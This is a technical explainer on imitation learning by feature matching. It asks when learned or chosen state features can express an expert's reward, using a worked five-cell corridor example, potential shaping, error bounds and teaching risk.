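# Whether learned state features contain the expert's reward: the span assumption in imitation by feature matching

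## Imitating an expert by matching features

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The expert may be a person at a steering wheel or another program that already does the job well. Feature matching, one of the older methods, describes every situation by a list of numbers, adds those numbers up along the expert's path, and searches for a way of behaving that yields the same totals. Whether a program that matches the totals also performs as well as the expert depends on which numbers are on the list.

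### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards. At each step, the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. A policy π is a rule that picks the action in each state, possibly at random. A reward function r assigns each state a number, where higher is better.

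A single reward says little about a task that goes on for a long time, so the agent's aim is a large return. This is the sum of all rewards along the path, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. When outcomes are random, a policy's return is the average over the paths it may produce.

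A corridor with five cells illustrates this. The cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, have rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in cell 3 and must move one cell left or right at every step. At either end, it can only move back inward. The discount factor is 0.9. Because the agent can't stay in cell 5, the best policy is to go right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5 forever. The expert is an agent that follows this policy.

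### Inferring the reward from the behaviour

An ordinary reinforcement learning program would receive the five rewards and work out that it should shuttle between 4 and 5. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the path 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, … and tries to infer rewards that explain it. One reason to do this is that people can often do something without being able to say what they are optimising. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives riding a bicycle as an example. Driving is another, since a driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane but would struggle to write down how much each matters relative to the others.

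The history section of *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Russell with the first formal statement of the problem, in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the difficulty that has shaped the field since. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because then no path is better than any other. In the corridor, a reward of 1 on cell 5 and 0 elsewhere would also produce exactly the expert's shuttling, as would many other rewards.

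Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each state without inferring a reward. It is simple, but the expert in the corridor never visits cells 1 and 2, so its demonstration contains no actions to copy there. In longer tasks, small errors carry the learner into such unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) attributes the method's need for large amounts of data to this compounding of errors.

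### Abbeel and Ng's formulation

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided degeneracy by no longer trying to recover the true reward. They looked only for a policy that does about as well as the expert under the true reward, whatever that reward may be. This would be impossible without a further assumption, and theirs concerns features.

A feature map φ is a function that turns each state into a list of d numbers, the features. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them:

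r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

The learner has φ and does not have the weights w. Ng and Russell had already used rewards of this linear form in 2000.

The next step is to add up features over time in the same way as rewards. The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the features along its path from the start:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …]

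The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are again a list of d numbers. If the reward is w·φ(s), the policy's return is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under any weights w. Feature matching therefore means imitating the expert by finding a policy whose feature expectations equal the expert's.

In the corridor the simplest feature map has one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The weights are then the five rewards themselves, and each feature expectation is a discounted count of visits. The expert is in cell 3 once, at step 0, then in cell 4 at every odd step and in cell 5 at every even step from step 2 on:

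cell 4: 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

cell 5: 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.26

| Cell | Reward | Steps at which the expert is there | Discounted visits | Share of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | never | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | never | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 5, … | 4.74 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 4, 6, … | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Total | | | 10 | 6.63 |

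The expert's feature expectations are (0, 0, 1, 4.74, 4.26), and its return is 0.5 × 4.74 + 1 × 4.26 = 6.63. The entries are discounted visit counts, and they add up to 10 because the expert is in exactly one cell at each step and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

(A matter of scale: Abbeel and Ng keep the features between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. The corridor's weights sum to 3. Dividing all five by 3 would meet the condition, and it would shrink every return by the same factor without changing which policy is best.)

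Features need not correspond to single places. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, use a maze with coloured cells, where the features are the red, green and blue components of the current cell's colour. With a discount factor of 0.75, demonstrations that linger on the green left-hand side give discounted totals of roughly (0.5, 3, 0.5), and the learner has to find a policy with the same three totals. Three numbers are much easier to handle than one per cell, but two cells of the same colour count as the same.

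### How the search goes

Abbeel and Ng also gave a procedure for finding a matching policy. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights, within a fixed length, that maximize the margin by which the expert's return exceeds that of every policy found so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning program finds the best policy for the reward defined by those weights, and this policy joins the collection. The loop repeats until the maximum margin drops below a tolerance ε. The designer can then look through the policies and pick one. Otherwise the procedure mixes them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations to within ε of the expert's. For d features, the loop ends after a number of rounds at most of the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) times a logarithm.

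Suppose the first policy in the corridor is the worst one, which goes left and shuttles between cells 2 and 1. Its feature expectations are (4.26, 4.74, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting them from the expert's gives (−4.26, −4.74, 0, 4.74, 4.26), and the weights with the widest margin point in this direction. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, call such a weight vector the witness. It describes the reward under which expert and learner differ most in return. The best policy for that reward goes right and shuttles between cells 4 and 5, so the learner's feature expectations match the expert's exactly after a single round.

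However, the learned weights put cell 4 slightly above cell 5, while the true reward makes cell 5 worth twice as much. The procedure has found the right behaviour through a wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng say that this can happen and that it does not affect their guarantee, which depends entirely on the match in feature expectations. The expert does not have to be optimal, but its feature expectations must be known or estimated from enough demonstrations.

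### Occupancy measures and successor features

Later methods state the same idea using two further quantities. The first is the occupancy measure, the discounted time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair. In the corridor, the expert's occupancy measure is 1 for stepping right from cell 3, 4.74 for stepping right from cell 4, 4.26 for stepping left from cell 5, and zero for everything else. The return is the sum of each entry times the reward there, and the feature expectations are the same sum with the features in place of the reward. With one feature per cell, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure over states.

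Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem that occupancy measures and policies correspond one to one. In any state the policy visits, the probability of an action is the time spent on that action there divided by the total time in that state. A learner that matches the expert's whole occupancy measure therefore copies the expert in every state the expert visits. Matching a handful of features is a weaker requirement, and how much weaker depends on which features are chosen.

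The second quantity generalizes the feature expectations to any starting state and action. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues introduced the term in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Successor features extend Dayan's successor representation (1993), which counts discounted future visits to each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calculates the successor representation for an agent that moves at random in a small maze. From one cell, the expected count is 5.97 for a nearby cell and 0.16 for one further away.

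Successor features obey a recursion. The total from here on is whatever the present state contributes, plus the discounted total from the next step on:

ψ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ·E[ψ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. (Barreto and colleagues attach features to transitions between states, which shifts the indices a little.) This is the same equation that reinforcement learning uses for returns, with features in the place of rewards, so the same algorithms can learn it. Jain and colleagues train a neural network on recorded steps. For each step they compare the network's output for (s, a) with φ(s) plus γ times the output for (s′, a′), the latter from an older copy of the network, and adjust the network to shrink the squared difference.

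In the corridor one can do this by hand. Start with all zeros and apply the recursion to the expert's policy again and again. The entry for stepping right from cell 4 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9), then (0, 0, 0, 1.81, 0.9), taking in one more step of the future each time, and it settles at (0, 0, 0, 5.26, 4.74). One more application gives the entry for stepping right from cell 3:

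(0, 0, 1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 0, 5.26, 4.74) = (0, 0, 1, 4.74, 4.26)

These are the expert's feature expectations. Averaging the successor features over starting states and first actions always gives the feature expectations. *SR-Reward* (2025) derives the corresponding relation for the occupancy measure. Successor features are also defined for first moves that the expert would not make. If the agent first steps left from cell 3 and then steps right wherever it can, its totals are (0, 0.9, 1.81, 3.84, 3.45) and its return is 4.92, so the one wrong step lowers the return by 1.71.

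In imitation, the recursion is useful in practice for estimating the learner's own feature totals, because it can learn from single steps. Jain and colleagues point out that adding up features along complete paths gives very noisy estimates when γ is near 1.

### What "known" features ask of the designer

Abbeel and Ng call their features "known", though choosing them takes a good deal of work. Their driving simulator had 15 features. Five indicated the car's lane, counting the verge on either side as a lane, and ten gave the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero meant a collision. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced each style, as far as one could tell by watching. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, so there was no return to report.

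The designer had to know beforehand that these driving styles depended on lanes and collisions. The designer must name everything the reward depends on, in a form that lets a weighted sum express the reward, but need not say how much a collision matters relative to a lane change, or even whether it is good or bad (the nasty driver's weight on collisions came out positive). Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving may be something like personal happiness, which is hard to express as a function of the state. Features supplied by a designer who already knows what the reward depends on are called privileged features.

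Their other experiment shows the benefit of knowing which features matter to the reward. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square blocks, gave a few blocks a positive reward, and used one feature per block. This made the reward a weighted sum of the features by construction, so the experiment could not have failed because the features were unable to express the reward. The learner needed fewer demonstrations when they kept only the features of the blocks that carried reward.

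There are two standard replies to the worry that the span assumption is too strong. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) argues that in practice the true cost (a reward with the sign reversed) usually depends on just a few key properties, and that only their weighting is unknown. This is reasonable for highway driving with five lane positions, but less obviously so for tasks where nobody has yet listed the properties. The other reply is that requiring a linear reward is hardly a restriction. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward is a weighted sum of features if one of the features is the reward itself, and Abbeel and Ng note that one feature per state-action pair would also work. Both remarks are correct, but the first assumes that the designer already has the reward, and the second gives up the short list of features. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, feature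 matching becomes matching the whole occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon explain that exact matching of this kind is of no practical use in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited and the learner would have to avoid all of them merely for lack of data. They also think that short lists often fail unless the features are "very carefully designed".

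The assumption of known features persists. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) still treats a reward that is linear in a known feature map as a common setting. The alternative is to learn the features from experience, without access to the reward. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* mentions this possibility in passing, and Jain and colleagues build their method on it. They acknowledge that without privileged information one cannot in general ensure that the features are rich enough to express the expert's reward, but they conjecture that features trained to distinguish many different behaviours will be rich enough.

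In the corridor, one feature per cell was a safe choice because it can express any reward over the five cells. Suppose instead that the features came from a neural network trained, without rewards, on an agent's wanderings up and down the corridor. A learner could still match the expert's feature expectations exactly, but it might not earn 6.63, because the learned features might not be able to express the expert's reward.

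## What it means for the reward to lie in the span of the features

The span of a feature map is the set of all weighted sums of its features, so Abbeel and Ng's assumption is that the expert's reward lies in the span. A learner usually matches the expert only approximately, so a useful guarantee also needs a limit on how large the weights can be. Jain and colleagues include such a limit. Their span condition is that some weight vector w satisfies

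r(s) = w·φ(s) for every state s, and ‖w‖ ≤ B

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and B is a fixed number. Abbeel and Ng in effect use B = 1, because they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which means the length is also at most 1.

### From matched features to equal returns

Write J(π) for the return of a policy π under the true reward, and π_E for the expert's policy. Under the span condition J(π) = w·μ(π), and the guarantee takes two lines:

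J(π_E) − J(π) = w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π))

≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖ ≤ B · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖

The step between the lines uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. So the gap in return is at most B times the distance between the feature expectations, and it is zero if they match exactly. The same argument works with the signs reversed, so the learner can't do much better than the expert either.

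In the corridor, with one feature per cell, the true weights (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) have length 1.58. The worst policy's feature expectations are a distance of 9.01 from the expert's. The bound therefore allows a gap of up to 14.25, and the actual gap is 13.26. The actual gap is smaller because the true weights do not point exactly along the difference in feature expectations. For the reward defined by Jain and colleagues' witness, which does point along that difference, the gap equals the bound, so tightening the bound requires knowing more about w than its length.

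B means little on its own, because dividing all features by ten makes the weight vector ten times as long and the distances one tenth as large, so their product stays the same.

In practice one has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that

2d/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ)

demonstrations are enough to bring the learner's return to within ε of the expert's with probability 1 − δ, where d is the number of features. For 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 19,000. It is a worst-case figure. The number of states does not appear in the formula, which is the advantage of a short list of features.

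### Features that determine the reward without expressing it

The span condition is stronger than the requirement that the features contain all the information the reward depends on. Suppose that the best place in the corridor is now the middle. Let x be the position measured from the centre, so that x runs from −2 to 2, and let the reward be −|x|. Then x determines the reward exactly. But if x is the only feature, the weighted sums are the multiples of x, which are straight lines, so none of them equals the reward, which peaks in the middle.

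When a linear regression predicts the reward −|x| from x, the slope of the best line is the sum of x·(−|x|) over the five cells, divided by the sum of x². The numerator is 4 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 4 = 0, so the best line is flat at the average reward of −1.2 and explains 0% of the reward's variance. A neural network that receives x as its input could predict the reward perfectly because it can fit a nonlinear function, but feature matching only adds up the features as they are.

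The best policy for this reward returns to the centre at every second step. Suppose the expert does this, tossing a coin each time to decide which side to step to. Its average total of x is 0 and its return is −4.74. A learner could instead toss a coin once, at the start, to choose a side, and then move back and forth forever between the outer two cells on that side. Its average total of x would also be 0, exactly matching the expert's, but its return would be −13.26, the lowest possible.

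A linear regression of the reward on the features therefore tests the span condition, but training a network to predict the reward from them doesn't. Jain and colleagues use such a regression, over the states that a policy visits, to define the weights for a given reward. A regression returns weights even when the fit is inexact, so one also has to check the residuals.

Adding |x| to the features would put the reward in their span. Adding x² instead would raise the explained variance from 0% to 92%, but the reward would still lie outside the span.

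A third option is to make the second feature x + 0.01·|x|, which is nearly a copy of x. This puts the reward in the span, because it equals 100 times the first feature minus 100 times the second, but the weight vector has length 141. The coin-tossing expert and the learner in the outer cells now differ by only 0.085 in their feature expectations, yet their returns still differ by 8.53. B would not matter if the feature expectations matched exactly, but with any estimation error, a reward that needs such large weights is hardly better than one outside the span.

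### Rewards inside the span, values outside it

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, and an action value is the expected return after a given first action. Much work on features in reinforcement learning is about approximating values by weighted sums of features. The span condition concerns rewards, and a reward can lie in the span even when the values computed from it do not.

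In the original corridor, the reward lies in the span of x but the values do not. The rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 equal x/2, so x alone satisfies the span condition with a weight of one half. If the agent steps right wherever it can, the values of the five cells are 3.92, 5.47, 6.63, 7.37 and 7.63. They rise by 1.55 at first and by only 0.26 at the end, whereas any multiple of x changes in equal steps. If these five values were the only feature, the values would lie in the span and the reward would not.

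Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, examine when both can lie in the span. They want to calculate successor features directly from the features, without training a network. This works if one step of the dynamics turns every feature into a weighted sum of the features. The simplest case is an eigenvector, a function that one step multiplies by a number λ. The successor feature is then the feature divided by 1 − γλ.

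For an agent that moves at random in the corridor, the list f = (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1) is such an eigenvector. Replacing each cell's entry with the average of its neighbours' entries gives the same list multiplied by 0.71. With γ = 0.9, the successor feature of f is 2.75·f. If the reward is f, the values of the random policy are also 2.75·f, so they lie in the span as well.

The action values do not lie in the span of f. The value of stepping right is the present reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell, which comes to (2.75, 0.71, −1.75, −3.18, −2.75), where the agent in the last cell has to step back. Every multiple of f is zero in the middle cell, where this list has −1.75. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues make the general argument that the average of all actions can preserve the span of state features even if some individual actions do not. There is no reason to expect every action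 to preserve it in a maze, since going right and then up may lead somewhere different from going up and then right if a wall blocks one of the routes.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that using features of states with separate reward weights for each action can fail in another way. If walls around the goal prevent the agent from ever entering it by moving up, then moving up never earns an immediate reward. The weights for that action are all zero, and so are its action values in every state, even where moving up would bring the agent closer to the goal. Their solution is to build the features over state-action pairs.

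None of this is necessary for feature matching with separately learned successor features. Jain and colleagues use one network for the features φ and another, which also receives the action, for the successor features ψ. The action value is w·ψ(s, a), a weighted sum of the successor features, which can take any shape the second network can learn. In the original corridor, the successor feature of x under the expert's policy is exactly twice the curve of values above, although no multiple of x has that shape. The reward has to lie in the span of φ, and the difficulty of representing values moves to training ψ.

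The problem returns for anyone who does without the second network. In their maze experiment, Côté-Gauthier and colleagues kept 128 eigenvectors for 336 state-action pairs, and their agents levelled off slightly below the maximum return. They attribute this to several approximations, including that the retained eigenvectors may not represent all rewards equally well, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

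### What the learner has to believe about the expert

Recovering the expert's reward, rather than its performance, requires a further assumption about what behaviour a reward produces, called a behavioural model. In the simplest model, the expert always takes a best action. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the expert takes better actions more often, and a temperature parameter sets how often it takes suboptimal ones.

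Real people fit neither model exactly. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), works out how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward starts to rank policies incorrectly. It includes results published with Alessandro Abate. A program that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert can have the wrong temperature without harm, but Skalse proves that it can tolerate no other error. For a wide range of behavioural models, a tiny mistake about the expert's discount factor can in principle lead to a very different reward.

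These results are less damaging to imitation than they may seem, because they concern assumptions about the expert's behaviour that the two-line proof doesn't make. Suppose that the expert in the original corridor blunders by stepping left at the start, which lowers its return to 4.92. A program that assumes a perfect expert would wrongly infer that left and right are equally good in cell 3, because the expert did both. A program that matches features would also get a return of 4.92, reproducing the blunder without a model of why the expert made it.

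A correct behavioural model does not make up for missing features either. Suppose again that the reward is −|x| and the only feature is x, and that the learner knows the expert is optimal. An optimal expert would go right if the weight on x were positive and left if it were negative. This expert keeps returning to the centre, so the only weight that fits is zero, which gives a reward of zero everywhere and makes every behaviour optimal.

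This example also shows that the span condition differs from realizability. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses that term for the assumption that the class of rewards under consideration contains some reward for which the expert is optimal, though not necessarily the expert's true reward. In the example, x satisfies realizability with a weight of zero but fails the span condition completely. If no reward in the class makes the expert optimal, the paper's procedure returns the one under which the expert comes closest to optimal. A program can therefore always produce weights that explain the expert more or less well, so their existence is weak evidence that the features can express the expert's reward.

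The span condition and the behavioural model interact when the goal is to learn the reward itself. Skalse shows that restricting the possible rewards to a smaller class, such as the span of some features, never makes the inferred reward more ambiguous. The restriction corrects for a wrong behavioural model only in special cases, where it makes the error equivalent to one that the model already tolerated. In Skalse's example, the agent can earn a reward only at its second step, so a wrong discount factor has the same effect as a wrong temperature. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that the reward is easier to identify when there are fewer features. Both findings assume that the true reward is in the smaller class, and removing features makes this less likely.

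### Rewards that no policy can influence

The span condition is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee. Some parts of a reward have no effect on which policy is better, and the features do not need to express them.

Let h be any function that assigns each state a number, within fixed limits. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add h(s) − γh(s′) to its reward. Along any path, the additions sum to

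[h(s₀) − γh(s₁)] + γ[h(s₁) − γh(s₂)] + γ²[h(s₂) − γh(s₃)] + … = h(s₀)

Everything cancels except the first term. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return changes by the same constant, the average of h over the starting states. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change to the reward in 1999 as potential shaping. If h is the same in every state, the change adds the same reward at every step, so a list of features never needs a constant feature.

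The corridor has a less obvious example. The agent must move at every step, so it is in cell 2 or 4 at every odd step, whatever it does. A reward of −0.5 for being in either of these cells adds −2.37 to every policy's return. (The corresponding h is −2.37 in cells 1, 3 and 5 and −2.63 in cells 2 and 4.) This settles the case of the feature x², which explained 92% of the reward −\|x\| and seemed to fall short:

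| Cell | x | True reward | −x²/2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

No policy can influence the part of the reward that x² can't express. A learner that matches the expert's total of x² therefore earns exactly the expert's return, even though the reward is outside the span.

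For problems with finitely many states and actions, one can state the exact condition. Allow features and rewards to depend on the action as well as the state. Matching the feature expectations guarantees equal returns, for any two policies, if and only if there are weights w and a function h such that

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + h(s) − γ·E[h(s′)]

for every state and action, where the average is over the next state s′. In short, the reward must lie in the span of the features plus the shaping terms. The earlier bound carries over as well. The contribution of h cancels when one subtracts the two returns, and the gap is again at most the length of w times the distance between the feature expectations.

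The condition is sufficient because of the cancellation above, and it is necessary because of the rule that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to describe occupancy measures. Under this rule, the discounted time in a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted time that flows in from other states. For the expert in the original corridor, the time in cell 4 is 0.9 × (1 + 4.26) = 4.74. Any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies the rule in every state is the occupancy measure of some policy.

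When we subtract one occupancy measure from another, the starting probabilities cancel, and the flow rule becomes the condition that this difference, multiplied entry by entry with any shaping term and summed, gives zero. If the two policies match in their features, the same sum with any feature in place of the shaping term is also zero. For the guarantee to hold, the sum with the reward must be zero too. Suppose the agent can reach every state. A policy that tries every action then spends some time on every state-action pair, so we can shift its occupancy measure slightly in any direction the flow rule permits and still have a valid occupancy measure. The reward must therefore give zero with every direction that gives zero with all features and shaping terms. By a standard fact of linear algebra, the reward is then a weighted sum of those features and shaping terms.

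In the special case without features, Skalse proves that two rewards give every policy the same return exactly when they differ only by a shaping term whose h averages zero at the start and by changes that average to zero over the next state. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and possibly continuous states, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) characterises shaping terms as the rewards under which no policy ever has an action that is better than its average one.

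Skalse's results also let us count how much the shaping terms contribute. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward has 400 numbers, and the choice of h accounts for 100 of them. To cover every possible reward, the features must account for the other 300. The corridor has 8 state-action pairs and 5 states, so its features must account for only 3. The discounted visits to cells 1, 4 and 5 determine the whole occupancy measure, so three features can replace the original five. In a large environment, this reduction is much too small for a short list of features to cover every reward.

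The exact condition is necessary only if the guarantee must hold for every policy the expert might follow. For a particular expert, a weaker condition may be enough. Suppose the only feature marks cell 5, and the expert moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 as before. Its total of 4.26 is the largest any policy can reach, and a learner can match it only by behaving exactly like the expert, so their returns are equal under any reward. The reward can also take any value in states the agent can't reach.

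A more serious limitation is that the shaping terms depend on how the world responds to actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward carries over to new dynamics only if it equals the true one up to a constant. The same caution applies to features. Suppose the agent in the corridor can now also stay where it is. An expert that steps to a cell next to the centre and stays there has a total x² of 9 and a return of −9 under −|x|. A learner could stay in the centre with probability 73% and otherwise walk to one end and stay there. Its average total x² is also 9, but its average return is −4.62. Matching x² no longer guarantees the same return, because the agent can now choose how much time to spend in cells 2 and 4. With |x| as the feature, the guarantee would hold under both sets of rules.

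## What the assumption costs when it fails and what it takes to make it hold

A short list of features may leave out something the reward depends on. A longer list leaves out less, but gives the learner more totals to estimate and match. There are bounds on both effects, and in the corridor we can compare those bounds with the actual results.

### When part of the reward is missing

For any weights w, the expert's reward is the part that the features express plus whatever is left over:

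r(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s)

The function e is the remainder, which is zero everywhere if the span condition holds. Write T(π) for the expected discounted total of e along the path of policy π. The gap in return between expert and learner is then

J(π_E) − J(π) = w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π)) + T(π_E) − T(π)

The first term is at most B times the distance between the feature expectations, as before. In the totals, each step contributes at most max|e|, the largest absolute value of e in any state, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1−γ). The learner's total may be as low as −max|e|/(1−γ) while the expert's is as high as max|e|/(1−γ), so

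J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ B·‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖ + 2·max|e|/(1−γ)

Abbeel and Ng mention in passing that the loss is on the order of max|e|. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, include the term 2·max|e|/(1−γ) in their main theorem, along with terms for inexact feature expectations, imperfect planning and demonstrations that stop early. Only the term for the remainder e has the factor 1/(1−γ), because an error in the reward recurs at every step.

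With max|e| = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.2 for γ = 0.9 and at most 2 for γ = 0.99. If rewards are at most 1, the largest possible returns are 10 and 100, so the extra loss is at most 2% of the largest return in both cases.

Some problems come close to this limit. Suppose the agent's first step takes it into one of two rooms that it can never leave. The features are the same in both rooms, but the reward is 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other. If the expert picks the better room and the learner the worse one, their features match but their returns differ by 0.18, and the bound is 0.2.

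Usually the bound is much looser. In the corridor with the reward −|x| and the single feature x, the best weight is zero, so max|e| = 2 and the bound allows a loss of 40. The coin-tossing expert and the learner in the outer cells differed by only 8.53. Part of the slack comes from counting a constant as an error, although constants don't matter. Replacing 2·max|e| with the difference between the largest and smallest values of e corrects this and halves the bound to 20. The rest comes from the corridor's rules, which prevent the agent from staying in the cell with the highest reward.

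With x² as the feature, the best weight is −0.6, which leaves a remainder of up to 0.4 and gives a bound of 8 on the loss. The true loss is zero, because the reward lies in the span of x² and the shaping terms. The remainder bound does not account for how the world responds to actions.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound uses the largest error over all states that the expert or the learner may visit. Usually, one can measure only the average error over a set of recorded states, which can be tiny even when the loss is large.

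Suppose the rewards are the original ones, which equal x/2, and |x| is the only feature. The expert's demonstration contains only cells 3, 4 and 5, where x is never negative, so |x|/2 equals the reward and a regression on the demonstration fits perfectly. The feature is wrong only in cells that the expert never visits. The expert's total of |x| is 13.26. A learner that goes left and shuttles between cells 2 and 1 has the same total, but it earns −6.63, while the expert earns 6.63.

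More varied data would reveal the problem, though perhaps only faintly. Suppose that 99% of the recorded states come from the expert and the other 1% is split equally between cells 1 and 2, where the errors of |x|/2 are 2 and 1. The average absolute error over the whole collection is then 0.015, which most people would call a good fit. The learner's average error is 1.33 per step, because it spends 90% of its discounted time in these two cells.

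Coverage, meaning how much of the relevant states and actions the data contain, links the two averages. If a policy's share of time in each state is at most C times that state's share of the data, the policy's average error is at most C times the average error on the data. In the example, the learner spends 47% of its time in cell 2, which makes up 0.5% of the data, so C is about 95. The bound therefore allows an error of 1.42 per step and a loss of 14.2, compared with an actual loss of 13.26. If the policy visits a state that is missing from the data, no finite C exists and the average error gives no bound.

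A small C is hard to ensure in advance because it depends on the states visited by policies that match the expert's totals. Those policies depend on the features, and the learner finds them only after the features are fixed.

### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, use an angle, rather than the worst state, to measure what is missing. They assume the true reward is w\*·φ(s), where φ(s) is a full list of features and w\* has length 1. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or mix several into one.

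The vectors v with Av = 0 make up the kernel of A. If the feature expectations of two policies differ by such a vector, the learner can't tell the policies apart. The teaching risk is the most that the true reward can change along a hidden direction of length at most 1:

ρ = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The vector w\* is the sum of a part inside the kernel, which the learner's features cannot express, and a part perpendicular to the kernel, which they can. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the part inside the kernel, which is also the cosine of the angle between w\* and the kernel. The reward lies in the span of the learner's features when ρ = 0, and they express none of it when ρ = 1.

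When A only drops features, the hidden part consists of the dropped weights. The corridor's weights, scaled to length 1, are (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63), and their squares are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A learner that sees only the middle cell has a risk of 1, because the squares of the hidden weights sum to 1. The risk falls to √0.6 = 0.77 if the learner sees cells 3 and 5, and to √0.2 = 0.45 if it sees cells 1, 3 and 5.

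Haug and colleagues use the same corridor, except that the agent starts in a random cell. When the expert starts in the middle, it visits cell 3 once and never returns. The mirror-image policy, which goes left and then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 1, also visits cell 3 once. It matches the expert in everything the learner can see, yet earns −6.63, the lowest possible return.

More demonstrations would not help, but different ones might. If the expert moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4, it earns only 2.37. The worst a matching learner can then do is move back and forth between cells 3 and 2, for a return of −2.37. An expert who knows what the learner's features leave out may therefore be able to raise the learner's worst-case return by demonstrating a worse policy.

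If the learner matches perfectly in its own features, the difference between the two policies' full feature expectations lies in the kernel. It follows directly from the definition that

|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ ρ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖

where μ refers to the full list of features. The distance on the right is at most the diameter, the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. In the corridor the diameter is 9.01. The table gives the resulting bound, converted back to the original rewards, and the largest gap that two perfectly matching policies can actually have.

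| Cells the learner sees | Teaching risk | Gap the bound allows | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 14.25 | 13.26 |
| 3, 5 | 0.77 | 11.04 | 4.74 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.45 | 6.37 | 4.74 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.32 | 4.51 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

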